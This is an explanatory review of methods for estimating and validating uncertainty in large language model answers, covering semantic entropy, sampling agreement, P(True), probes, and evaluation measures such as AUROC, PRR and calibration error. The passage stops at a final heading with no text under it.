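# Validating uncertainty estimates for large language model outputs

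## What it would mean for a score to track what a model knows

Uncertainty estimation for large language models gives each answer an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the model is less sure. People who deploy models want these scores because models answer almost anything, and do so equally fluently whether they are right or wrong. A dependable score would let a system withhold a doubtful answer, look something up first, or pass the question to a person. Some scores measure how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly. Others come from asking the model how likely it is to be right, or from reading its internal activations. It is hard to establish whether any of these scores measures what a model knows, because researchers mean several things by "what a model knows" and no dataset records any of those things.

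### A distribution over answers

A language model does not store one answer per question. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling procedure picks a token, appends it to the text, and the model runs again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

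where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. A procedure that always takes the likeliest token gives the same answer each time. One that draws tokens at random gives different answers, though many of them differ only in wording: "Paris" and "It's Paris" are two strings but one answer. Adding up the probabilities of all the strings that share a meaning gives a distribution over answers.

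A model's answers to the same prompt sometimes differ in substance. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They call wrong answers that are arbitrary in this way "confabulations" and distinguish them from errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. The looser term "hallucination" covers both.

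In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models answer even when they lack the fact because training and grading reward a guess over an admission of ignorance, much as an exam does when a blank answer earns no points. Better models still have this problem. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall across several fields, the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1.

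### Why answers vary

If a model spreads its answers over three possibilities, that may or may not be a bad sign, depending on the question. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", which has one right answer, insulin. A model that says insulin on some tries and cortisol or dopamine on others has epistemic uncertainty, which means it lacks knowledge that more data or a better model could supply.

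The question "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several right answers, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors, some more likely than others. A model whose answers vary among these may still know everything relevant to the question. This variation is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more knowledge would not remove it because it comes from the question having several right answers. The spread of sampled answers alone therefore cannot distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that knows several right answers.

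### Three things people mean by epistemic uncertainty

At least three quantities are called "uncertainty due to what the model does not know," so the phrase does not specify what to measure.

The oldest of them is Bayesian. Many settings of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would fit the training data about equally well, and a Bayesian gives each setting a probability in light of the data. Epistemic uncertainty is how much the models with plausible settings disagree about the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as the mutual information between answer and parameters, or how much learning the answer would reveal about which parameters are right. If half the plausible models always answer "insulin" and the other half always answer "cortisol", the disagreement is complete.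 If every plausible model spreads its answers over the same three diabetes drugs in the same proportions, the disagreement is zero, however varied the answers.

Researchers approximate epistemic uncertainty in small networks by training several copies separately and comparing their predictions. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, regard the usual approximations as out of reach for large language models, which have too many parameters and often keep them private. Bayesians also disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner with two remaining hypotheses about a yes-or-no event, that it is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how far the remaining hypotheses contradict each other, but close to its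 minimum if measured by how many remain.

Tomov and colleagues instead compare the model's distribution over answers with the true one, and define epistemic uncertainty as the distance between them. For the insulin question, the true distribution puts all the probability on insulin, while for the medication question it spreads the probability over the valid drugs. The true distribution is usually unknown. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also defines epistemic uncertainty as such a gap, but replaces the true distribution with the output of the same model under the best possible prompt. This makes the quantity easier to approximate, but it counts as ignorance only what a better prompt could fix.

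The remaining meaning is a degree of belief. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, suppose that a model has a credence between 0 and 1 in each possible answer, and that its credences in rival answers add up to one. They take the idea from the philosophy of probability, where a credence of 0.7 in "insulin" means that 70 cents is a fair price for a contract that pays a dollar if "insulin" is correct. Uncertainty in this sense is low whenever the model places nearly all its credence in one answer, whether or not that answer is true.

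Matta and colleagues treat coherent credence as a standard to hold models to, without assuming that models meet it. Even if a model has such credences, nobody can observe them. An observer can see how often each answer comes up in sampling, but the randomness in those answers comes from the sampling procedure. Methods that count agreement among samples therefore rely on a further assumption, usually unstated, that a model which says "insulin" seven times in ten is 70% confident in insulin.

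There is some reason to think that either a model's credences are incoherent or its samples do not reveal them. In one test, Matta and colleagues used questions that take two steps. Getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right, so a coherent believer can never be more confident about the whole than about that step. They measured confidence by agreement among 16 samples from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it was higher for the whole question than for the second step on 31% of questions. Noise from using only 16 samples may explain some of these cases, but Matta and colleagues report that the discrepancies were often substantial.

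Now take a model that is certain and wrong. It answers the insulin question with "cortisol" 99 times in 100.

The model's epistemic uncertainty is high when measured by distance from the truth, since at most 1% of its probability is left for the right answer. It is low when measured by degree of belief, assuming the samples reveal that belief. The Bayesian quantity depends on whether other plausible models make the same mistake. If the training texts repeated the mistake so often that any model fitted to them would absorb it, the plausible models all agree and uncertainty is low. If this model picked up the mistake through some accident of training, the others would give different answers from it and uncertainty would be high.

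A single number therefore cannot serve all three meanings, and it matters which one a user needs. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know how close it is to the truth. A score computed from the model alone has no access to the truth and can at best reflect something like the model's belief, so it is a good guide to error only to the extent that confident mistakes are rare. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy, their measure of how widely sampled answers spread once grouped by meaning, does not protect against a model's systematic errors. Other signals may detect some of these errors. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small model's samples agree on a wrong answer to a mathematics question, but its internal state lies close to a direction that the researchers associate with uncertainty.

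### Correctness as a stand-in

A dataset can record the correct answer to a question, such as "insulin", but not how unsure a given model was. Liang and colleagues state that uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers test a score against some target that does have one. They nearly always use correctness. They pose a large set of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and check whether the wrong answers tended to get higher uncertainty scores. Bakman and colleagues observe that most researchers in this area are trying to measure epistemic uncertainty, though they rarely say so, and that they judge their methods by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

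*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gets around the missing column by using three invented settings in which the true probabilities are known. In one, a program generates companies with hidden and visible traits, applies a fixed rule to decide which ones default on their debts, and writes a memo that gives only the visible traits. Because Dai and colleagues wrote the program, they can calculate the exact chance of default given the memo, 12.3% in one example, and compare it with the probability that a model reports. With real companies, they would see only whether each firm defaulted, and a single outcome is weak evidence about whether 12.3% was right. In invented settings like these, the method measures exactly how far a model's stated probabilities are from the true ones. It does not measure the model's internal confidence, and it does not carry over to questions such as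 the target of sotorasib, where the fact is settled and the only uncertainty is whether the model has learned it.

For ordinary factual questions, then, correctness has to stand in for knowledge, though it does so only loosely. A model split evenly between G12C and G12D is right on half its tries and equally unsure on all of them. The model with the cortisol misconception is wrong every time and shows no doubt. Averaging over many questions removes the effect of lucky guesses, which is why the test is worth running, but it doesn't remove the effect of a shared misconception or anything else that makes scores and errors rise together for a reason other than the model's ignorance of the particular fact.

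### Two readings of a good result

Farquhar and colleagues report that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of task and model. A random score would give 50%.

Most people take the score to track what this model knows about this question. On that reading, the answers about sotorasib scatter because the model never properly learned what sotorasib targets. Alternatively, the score might track features of questions that models often get wrong, such as an obscure subject or a long calculation. It would then be high for such a question whether or not this model knew the answer.

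*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) distinguishes model-side from question-side information. Its examples concern probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether it will answer correctly. Suppose a model is strong in science and weak in history. A probe that has only learned to recognise history questions will predict errors fairly well, but it cannot distinguish history facts the model knows from those it doesn't. Question format offers a similar shortcut, because a guess is right half the time on a two-way choice and almost never on an open question.

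Semantic entropy involves no training on past errors, so it cannot learn shortcuts like these. It could still depend on the question itself, because a question that asks for a year allows more distinct answers than a yes-or-no question.

Some evidence shows that a model's uncertainty scores carry information about how hard questions are for models in general. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics. They defined a problem's difficulty for a given model as the share of other models, from a pool of eight, that got it wrong. One model's semantic entropy had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with this measure on both collections. Among only the problems that the model itself had answered correctly, the correlation was still 0.40 on one collection and 0.48 on the other.

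Bao and colleagues show that difficulty and this model's own uncertainty are correlated, so a score could get a good result by tracking either. Their result does not confirm the rival reading, because a model that barely solves a hard problem may really have been less sure of its answer. A score that tracked the model's knowledge perfectly would then also be higher on that problem.

A company that always filters answers to the same kinds of question can use any score that predicts errors, whether or not it tracks what the model knows. The distinction matters when the kinds of question change, or when two questions look alike and the model knows the answer to only one.

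Telling the readings apart requires holding the question fixed while varying the knowledge, for example by comparing two models on a question that only one can answer. An uncertainty score that tracks knowledge should be higher for the model that cannot answer, while a score that reflects only the question will be about the same for both. The comparison needs some questions that only the first model can answer and some that only the second can. Otherwise, the score could be higher for the model that cannot answer just because that model is weaker and its answers vary more on every question.

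An evaluator can apply the same idea to a single model by grouping questions by how many other models fail them, then checking whether the score still ranks this model's errors above its correct answers within each group. A score that reflected only shared difficulty would do no better than guessing within a group. Seo and colleagues instead propose estimating how well one could predict the errors from the question alone, and crediting the model-side information only with the improvement beyond that.

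*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's chance of success from a record of its past attempts at similar tasks, including its stated confidence and the outcome of each attempt. Using a different model's record usually made the estimates only slightly worse, but they failed where the two models got different tasks wrong. On most questions, it seems, knowing how another model performs is nearly as useful as knowing how this one does. A benchmark made up mainly of such questions therefore provides little evidence about whether a score tracks what a particular model knows or how well models perform in general.

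## How the scores are computed

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times for the target of the drug sotorasib. Six answers mean KRAS G12C, three mean KRAS G12D and one means KRAS G12V. The researcher then asks the model how sure it is of G12C, and it replies 90%. These numbers are enough to compute most of the scores in use.

The methods require different levels of access to the model. Every user can see the model's text, and some companies also release token probabilities, but usually only someone who runs the model can read its internal activations. Farquhar and colleagues could get only text from GPT-4 when they tested it, so they devised a version of semantic entropy that can be computed from text alone.

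### Token probabilities

The scores that need the least extra computation use probabilities that the model already computes as it writes. Sequence likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and a low value suggests uncertainty. But the product shrinks with every token, so a full sentence looks less certain than a short phrase with the same content. If each token has probability 0.9, a two-token answer has a likelihood of 0.81 and a ten-token answer has a likelihood of 0.35.

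Length normalisation corrects for this by averaging over the $T$ tokens:

$$\ell(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Perplexity is $e^{\ell(y)}$, although *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for the average itself. Both answers above have a perplexity of 1.11. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), who introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that dividing by length means assuming that longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones. The assumption fails if a model tends to write more when it is unsure.

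Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. In a ten-token sentence about sotorasib, nine tokens might have probability 0.99 while the final letter, C or D, has probability 0.5. The average is about 0.92 per token, even though the choice of letter is a coin toss. Xia and colleagues list two remedies: scoring the answer by its least likely token, or weighting tokens by how much they contribute to the meaning.

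Using token probabilities to score uncertainty about a fact assumes that uncertainty about the wording reflects it. This assumption fails when the model is only choosing between phrasings of the same answer. For example, "Paris" may have a low probability because "It's Paris" has a high one.

### Agreement among samples

Sampling gets around differences of wording, provided that something sorts the answers by meaning. If $n_c$ of $M$ sampled answers have meaning $c$, the majority share is

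$$\max_c \frac{n_c}{M},$$

which is 0.6 for sotorasib. Subtracting it from 1 gives an uncertainty score of 0.4. The method needs only text but multiplies the cost of generation by the number of samples.

Researchers sort and count sampled answers in different ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question and, outside mathematics, had a second language model reduce each to a short standard form. Matta and colleagues drew 16 and left out refusals and unfinished answers. Leaving these out can make a model look more consistent than it is. For example, a model that declined twelve times and gave the same answer four times would get a majority share of 1.

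Cruder measures of agreement include the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples (0.3 here) and the average word overlap between pairs of answers. Some methods paraphrase the question before each sample, so the score also reflects the model's sensitivity to wording.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model's true rate of answering G12C is 60%, the share of G12C answers among ten samples has a standard error of about 0.15, so five or seven such answers would be unremarkable.

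### Semantic entropy

The majority share ignores how the remaining answers divide. Groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 also give 0.6, though the model is then scattering its answers more widely. Entropy depends on the whole distribution. Over groups with probabilities $p_c$ it is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning. With ten samples, its maximum is $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

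Farquhar and colleagues compute the entropy from ten sampled answers. They draw another answer separately, at a setting that favours the most likely tokens, and mark that one right or wrong. The entropy is therefore a score for the question, and would be the same whether the marked answer was G12C or G12V.

The second step groups the answers by two-way entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. The test's input includes the question with each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a statement. For this test, Kuhn and colleagues use DeBERTa, a small language model trained to recognise entailment, while Farquhar and colleagues prompt GPT-3.5 to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

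The procedure takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. An answer joins the group it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none. If all ten answers differ, this takes 45 comparisons in each direction. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, but each uses a small classifier and takes little compute relative to generating an answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimate that the whole method takes five to ten times as much compute as answering once.

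The last step turns the groups into probabilities. Discrete semantic entropy uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only text. For sotorasib,

$$-(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.1\log 0.1) \approx 0.90.$$

The likelihood-weighted version needs token probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each group, then divides by the total so that the group probabilities sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities, though they acknowledge that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. They report that the two versions perform about equally well.

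Values from different papers are not always comparable. Kuhn and colleagues' published formula averages $-\log p_c$ over the groups with equal weights, while the later formula weights each group by its probability, which gives the entropy. For two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the equal-weight average is 1.20 and the entropy is 0.33.

#### Errors in grouping

Suppose that, of the six G12C answers, four read "KRAS G12C" and two read "KRAS with cysteine in place of glycine at position 12". These mean the same thing, but an entailment classifier might put them in separate groups. The groups would then contain 4, 2, 3 and 1 answers. Semantic entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.28 and the majority share would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, although the model's answers had not changed. In general, splitting a group of probability $p_c$ adds $p_c$ times the entropy of the split, so a mistaken split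 raises the entropy most in the largest group. Splitting the group of three into two and one would raise the entropy only to 1.09 and leave the majority share at 0.6.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make here. The three answers differ only in their last letter, so a classifier that missed this difference would put all ten samples in one group, giving an entropy of 0 and a majority share of 1.

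Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it was correct in 92.7% of cases for trivia questions and 95.5% for questions about a given passage. Some of the remaining problems come from the rule that two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the answers went into separate groups and the model looked uncertain.

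Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty with "queen elizabeth" and "queen elizabeth ii" in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They keep the two answers in separate groups but record that one entails the other, and their measure treats the vaguer answer as covering both. They also observe that classifiers' results are not always transitive, so A may match B and B may match C even though A does not match C. Comparing each new answer with only one member of a group can therefore produce groups whose answers do not all match.

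#### Answers that never came up

A small sample misses rare answers, and the likelihood-weighted version of semantic entropy discards the evidence that they exist. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues give an example in which the sampled answers, after grouping, have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which leaves 0.2 for unseen answers. In a second case, these four probabilities are halved, which leaves 0.6. Semantic entropy is the same in both cases because dividing each probability by the total gives the same four numbers. Their own measure is higher in the second case.

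Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, treat the entropy as unknown and estimate it from both the counts and the probabilities. A meaning must be at least as probable as the distinct strings already found for it combined. If the first sampled string has probability 0.9, its meaning has at least that probability, and the entropy can't be large. This bound lets their method give a usable estimate from a single sample. The method can also stop early on easy questions and draw more samples for hard ones.

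#### Longer answers and graphs

A paragraph contains many claims, so two paragraphs rarely match as wholes. To score biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a model break each text into factual claims and write questions that each claim could answer. For each question, they sampled three new answers, added the original claim, and computed the entropy of the set. They then averaged the entropies over the questions.

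Graph-based methods replace the yes-or-no test of sameness with a degree of similarity between each pair of answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a common version. It puts the similarities, averaged over the two directions, in a matrix $W$ and the row totals in a diagonal matrix $D$, and computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k),$$

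where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $L$. If every similarity were exactly 0 or 1, $U$ would simply count the groups: 3 for sotorasib, whatever their sizes. With intermediate similarities it gives a fractional count, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can add up to something between one meaning and two. The method needs only text, and it costs the samples plus a comparison of every pair.

Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty these scores measure. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) presents semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues aim to estimate the total of the two.

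### Asking the model

P(True) comes from putting an answer back to the model and asking whether it is correct. In the simplest form, which *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses, the prompt gives the question and the answer and asks for a single word, "True" or "False". The score is the probability of the token "True", whatever word the model goes on to produce. Matta and colleagues divide by the combined probability of the two options:

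$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

If "True" has probability 0.6 and "False" 0.15, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.8. The score ignores the remaining 0.25, which is on other tokens. Keeling and Street (2024) object to this step in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* because some of the ignored tokens, such as "probably" or "unsure", also express an attitude to the claim. They see no obvious way to combine, say, a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

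Farquhar and colleagues tested a more elaborate version. The prompt starts with up to 20 worked examples, each with a question, its sampled answers and the correct verdict. It then lists all the sampled answers to the new question, followed by the answer to judge and the options "(a) True" and "(b) False". The model can therefore learn from the examples that widely varying answers tend to be wrong. This version needs the samples as well as the token probabilities, while the simple one takes a single short query.

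Stated confidence can be obtained from the model's text output alone. A one-step prompt asks for an answer and a percentage together. A two-step prompt shows the model its earlier answer and asks, in the wording of *Delusions of Large Language Models*, "How confident are you in the above answer (0-100%)?" Other prompts ask for several candidate answers with a confidence for each, words such as "likely" instead of numbers, or a confidence at each reasoning step. The layout of the conversation can also vary. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares prompts in which the answer appears as the model's own message with prompts in which the user supplies it.

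Both methods assume that the model introspects accurately, as Matta and colleagues put it, and stated confidence also assumes that the model puts the result into words well. The stated number is also sampled, and Keeling and Street point out that a model that replies 90% might have replied 80% on another try. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that stated confidence varies even among responses that give the same answer.

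For sotorasib, the model states 90% while only 60% of its samples agree. Such conflicts seem to be common. Chen and colleagues used semantic entropy and P(True) separately to select the 10% of a set of science questions on which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was most uncertain. The overlap between the two selections was 8% of their union. Each method therefore flagged about 15 of every 100 questions flagged by the other, where chance alone would give 10. At most one of these two scores can be a good measure of the gaps in that model's knowledge.

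### Probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A probe takes one of these lists as input. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability.

Researchers fit a correctness probe's weights using questions whose answers they have marked right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on 400 questions from each dataset, using the final hidden state. Using a probe means assuming that a weighted sum of the hidden-state values can indicate error, and that the same relationship holds for new questions.

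Kossen and colleagues train probes to predict semantic entropy. They sample ten answers to each training question, compute the discrete semantic entropy, and label the question "high" or "low" using the cut-off that makes the values within each class most alike. They then train the probe to predict that label from a single hidden state, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Sampling is needed only for training, so computing a score afterwards takes almost no extra compute. Because the probe approximates semantic entropy, it inherits any errors in grouping the answers by meaning, along with whatever semantic entropy misses.

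The hidden state can come from the end of the answer or from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. The second option takes even less compute, because a system can decide not to answer before generating any text.

### The assumption that samples reveal belief

Majority share, semantic entropy and the graph-based scores all rest on the assumption that samples reveal credence. Matta and colleagues call its exact form sampling faithfulness:

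$$g(c \mid x) = b(c \mid x) \quad \text{for every question } x \text{ and meaning } c.$$

Here $g$ is the probability that a sampled answer has meaning $c$, and $b$ is the model's credence that $c$ is correct. A score used only to rank questions needs only the weaker assumption that answers vary more when the model is less sure.

Temperature strains the equality. It is a number $T$ that the user sets, and it divides the model's raw token scores $z_k$ before they become probabilities:

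$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a single token determines whether a model answers G12C, G12D or G12V, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59. At temperature 2, the entropy rises to 1.04. The model's parameters don't change, so at most one of these distributions can match the model's credence, if it has one.

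Keeling and Street suggest sampling from all tokens at temperature 1, the usual value in training. Studies commonly use other settings. Kuhn and colleagues and Matta and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used temperature 1 but sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, and among those only from the top ones that together made up 90% of the probability, so some rare answers could never appear. These choices may not change how questions rank by uncertainty, since a lower temperature makes answers to every question more uniform. Keeling and Street also find no account of why a model's credences should show up in its samples, even with ideal settings.

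Nakkiran and colleagues partly explain why the majority share, the fraction of a model's answers that match its most common one, tends to equal accuracy in base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Suppose that, across all the questions where a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is right on only 60%. Moving some probability away from that answer would improve the model's predictions. Training should produce this improvement if it is easy to learn, which it is when the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. The link between calibration and improvable predictions is a theorem, but the later steps rest on weaker proofs and on experiments. Majority share matched accuracy in nearly all the base models they tested without step-by-step reasoning, which ranged from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters.

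That result gives the majority share a meaning it would otherwise lack, but it concerns averages over many questions and doesn't establish that 70% is the model's credence on any one of them.

Fine-tuning removes the reason to expect even this. Suppose the sotorasib model were trained further with a reward for each correct answer. If its best guess were G12C, with a 60% chance of being right, it would get the most reward on average by giving that answer every time. Its samples would then all agree, even though it had learned nothing more about the drug. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and one fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than a third that had also been trained on preferences between answers.

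Training on human feedback can damage uncertainty estimates in ways that calibration does not show. Matta and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained on human feedback, using 200 questions per task. Calibration improved slightly, but the AUROC of agreement among samples fell from 0.59 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

The argument also fails for step-by-step reasoning, because the model can't predict at the outset what answer it will reach. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned in steps were less consistent than accurate. Their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small plurality.

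### Which scores are fitted to labelled answers

A method is fitted if it learns from answers marked right or wrong. A probe trained this way can come to rely on shortcuts, such as recognising history questions.

| Score | Access | Added cost per question | Fitted to labelled answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood, perplexity | Token probabilities | None | No |
| Majority share | Text | About 10 samples, plus grouping | No |
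| Semantic entropy, discrete | Text | About 10 samples, plus grouping | No |
| Semantic entropy, likelihood-weighted | Text and token probabilities | About 10 samples, plus grouping | No |
| Graph-based scores | Text | About 10 samples, plus pairwise similarities | No |
| P(True), simple prompt | Token probabilities | One short query | No |
| P(True) with worked examples | Text and token probabilities | About 10 samples and a long prompt | Yes, through the prompt |
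| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens or one query | Not unless the model was trained for it |
| Correctness probe | Hidden states | Almost none | Yes |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | Almost none | No; fitted to semantic entropy |

Some of these entries depend on the model as well as the method. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training in which a model earns a point for a correct answer and loses the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). The model loses 0.81 for a wrong answer stated with 90% confidence and 0.01 for one stated with 10%. Its confidence is therefore fitted to labels, as a probe is. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* describes similar training for the distribution of sampled answers, so semantic entropy computed on that model is also a fitted score.

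Labels can also influence the choice of settings. Kuhn and colleagues recommend a temperature of 0.5 because it gave the highest AUROC on trivia questions with known answers. This is a very limited form of fitting, since a single temperature can hardly encode which subjects a model gets wrong, whereas a linear probe on a 7-billion-parameter model typically has about four thousand weights that could.

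## The standard test of scores against correct answers

Researchers test a score against correct answers by building a table with one row per question. Each row holds the uncertainty score for the model's answer and a label marking that answer right or wrong. A formula then turns the table into a single number.

Farquhar and colleagues, for example, drew 400 test questions from each of five datasets and prompted models to answer in one sentence. They showed GPT-4 the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked whether the two answers meant the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues used a rule that took less computation, counting an answer as right if its Rouge-L score against the reference exceeded 0.3. Rouge-L measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Both the GPT-4 comparison and the Rouge-L rule mislabel some answers.

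### Ranking wrong answers above right ones

In use, a system flags every answer whose uncertainty score exceeds some threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more right answers. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one:

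$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|W|\,|R|}\sum_{i \in W}\sum_{j \in R}\left(\mathbf{1}[u_i > u_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[u_i = u_j]\right).$$

Here $W$ and $R$ are the sets of wrong and right answers, $u_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as half.

Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three right answers have scores of 0.0, 0.2 and 0.9, and its two wrong answers have scores of 0.5 and 1.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 1.1 is above all three right answers, and the one at 0.5 is above all but the right answer at 0.9. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

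The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling or squaring all five leaves it at 0.83, so researchers can use it to compare an entropy with a probability. For the same reason, they can't tell from the AUROC alone where to set the threshold or how many errors will get past it.

### Accuracy after rejection

The accuracy-rejection curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects more answers, starting with the most uncertain. In the example, the model is 60% accurate before any rejections. Rejecting the answer with an uncertainty score of 1.1 raises accuracy on the rest to 75%. Rejecting the answer at 0.9 as well lowers it to 67%, because that answer was right. Rejecting the answer at 0.5 too leaves two answers, both right.

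Farquhar and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it. In this small example, the area is roughly the average of the five accuracies from keeping one answer up to keeping all five, which is 0.803. The best possible ranking would put both wrong answers last and give 0.87. A random ranking would give 0.6 on average. Both values depend on the model's accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time, even random scores give an area of about 0.9. This makes areas hard to compare between models.

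The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for this by measuring how far a score gets from the random ranking to the best one:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}} = \frac{0.803 - 0.6}{0.87 - 0.6} \approx 0.75.$$

A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse than random. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) uses PRR as its main measure and runs many methods on the same tasks with shared software. PRR also works when answers have degrees of quality, as translations do. AUROC requires a cut-off between right and wrong, and Vashurin and colleagues object that researchers have chosen this cut-off arbitrarily, which makes results from different papers impossible to compare.

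### Calibration

A third kind of measure applies to scores that are meant as probabilities. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$. This is the expected calibration error. If a bin holds 20 answers with an average confidence of 0.8 and 14 of them are right, its gap is 0.1.

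A score can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for finding errors. If all five answers in the example had a confidence of 0.6, the model's overall accuracy, they would fall in one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so the calibration error would be zero. But every pair of answers would be tied, so the AUROC would be 0.5. A score can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If the right answers had a confidence of 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.98, the AUROC would be 1, but the calibration error, using bins a tenth wide, would be about 0.39.

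Calibration is also fairly easy to repair. Vashurin and colleagues measure the quality of a set of answers, then fit a curve that converts each uncertainty score into the average quality of answers with similar scores. One version of their method keeps the answers ranked in the same order, so it can improve calibration without adding information about which answers are wrong. Good calibration after such a conversion is therefore little evidence that a score reflects what the model knows. Calibration matters most for stated confidence, which users read as a probability.

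Kuhn and colleagues had a practical reason to prefer AUROC. Checking the calibration of a model's own probabilities on open-ended questions would require summing the probability of every possible wording of the right answer, which is not feasible.

### The founding results for semantic entropy

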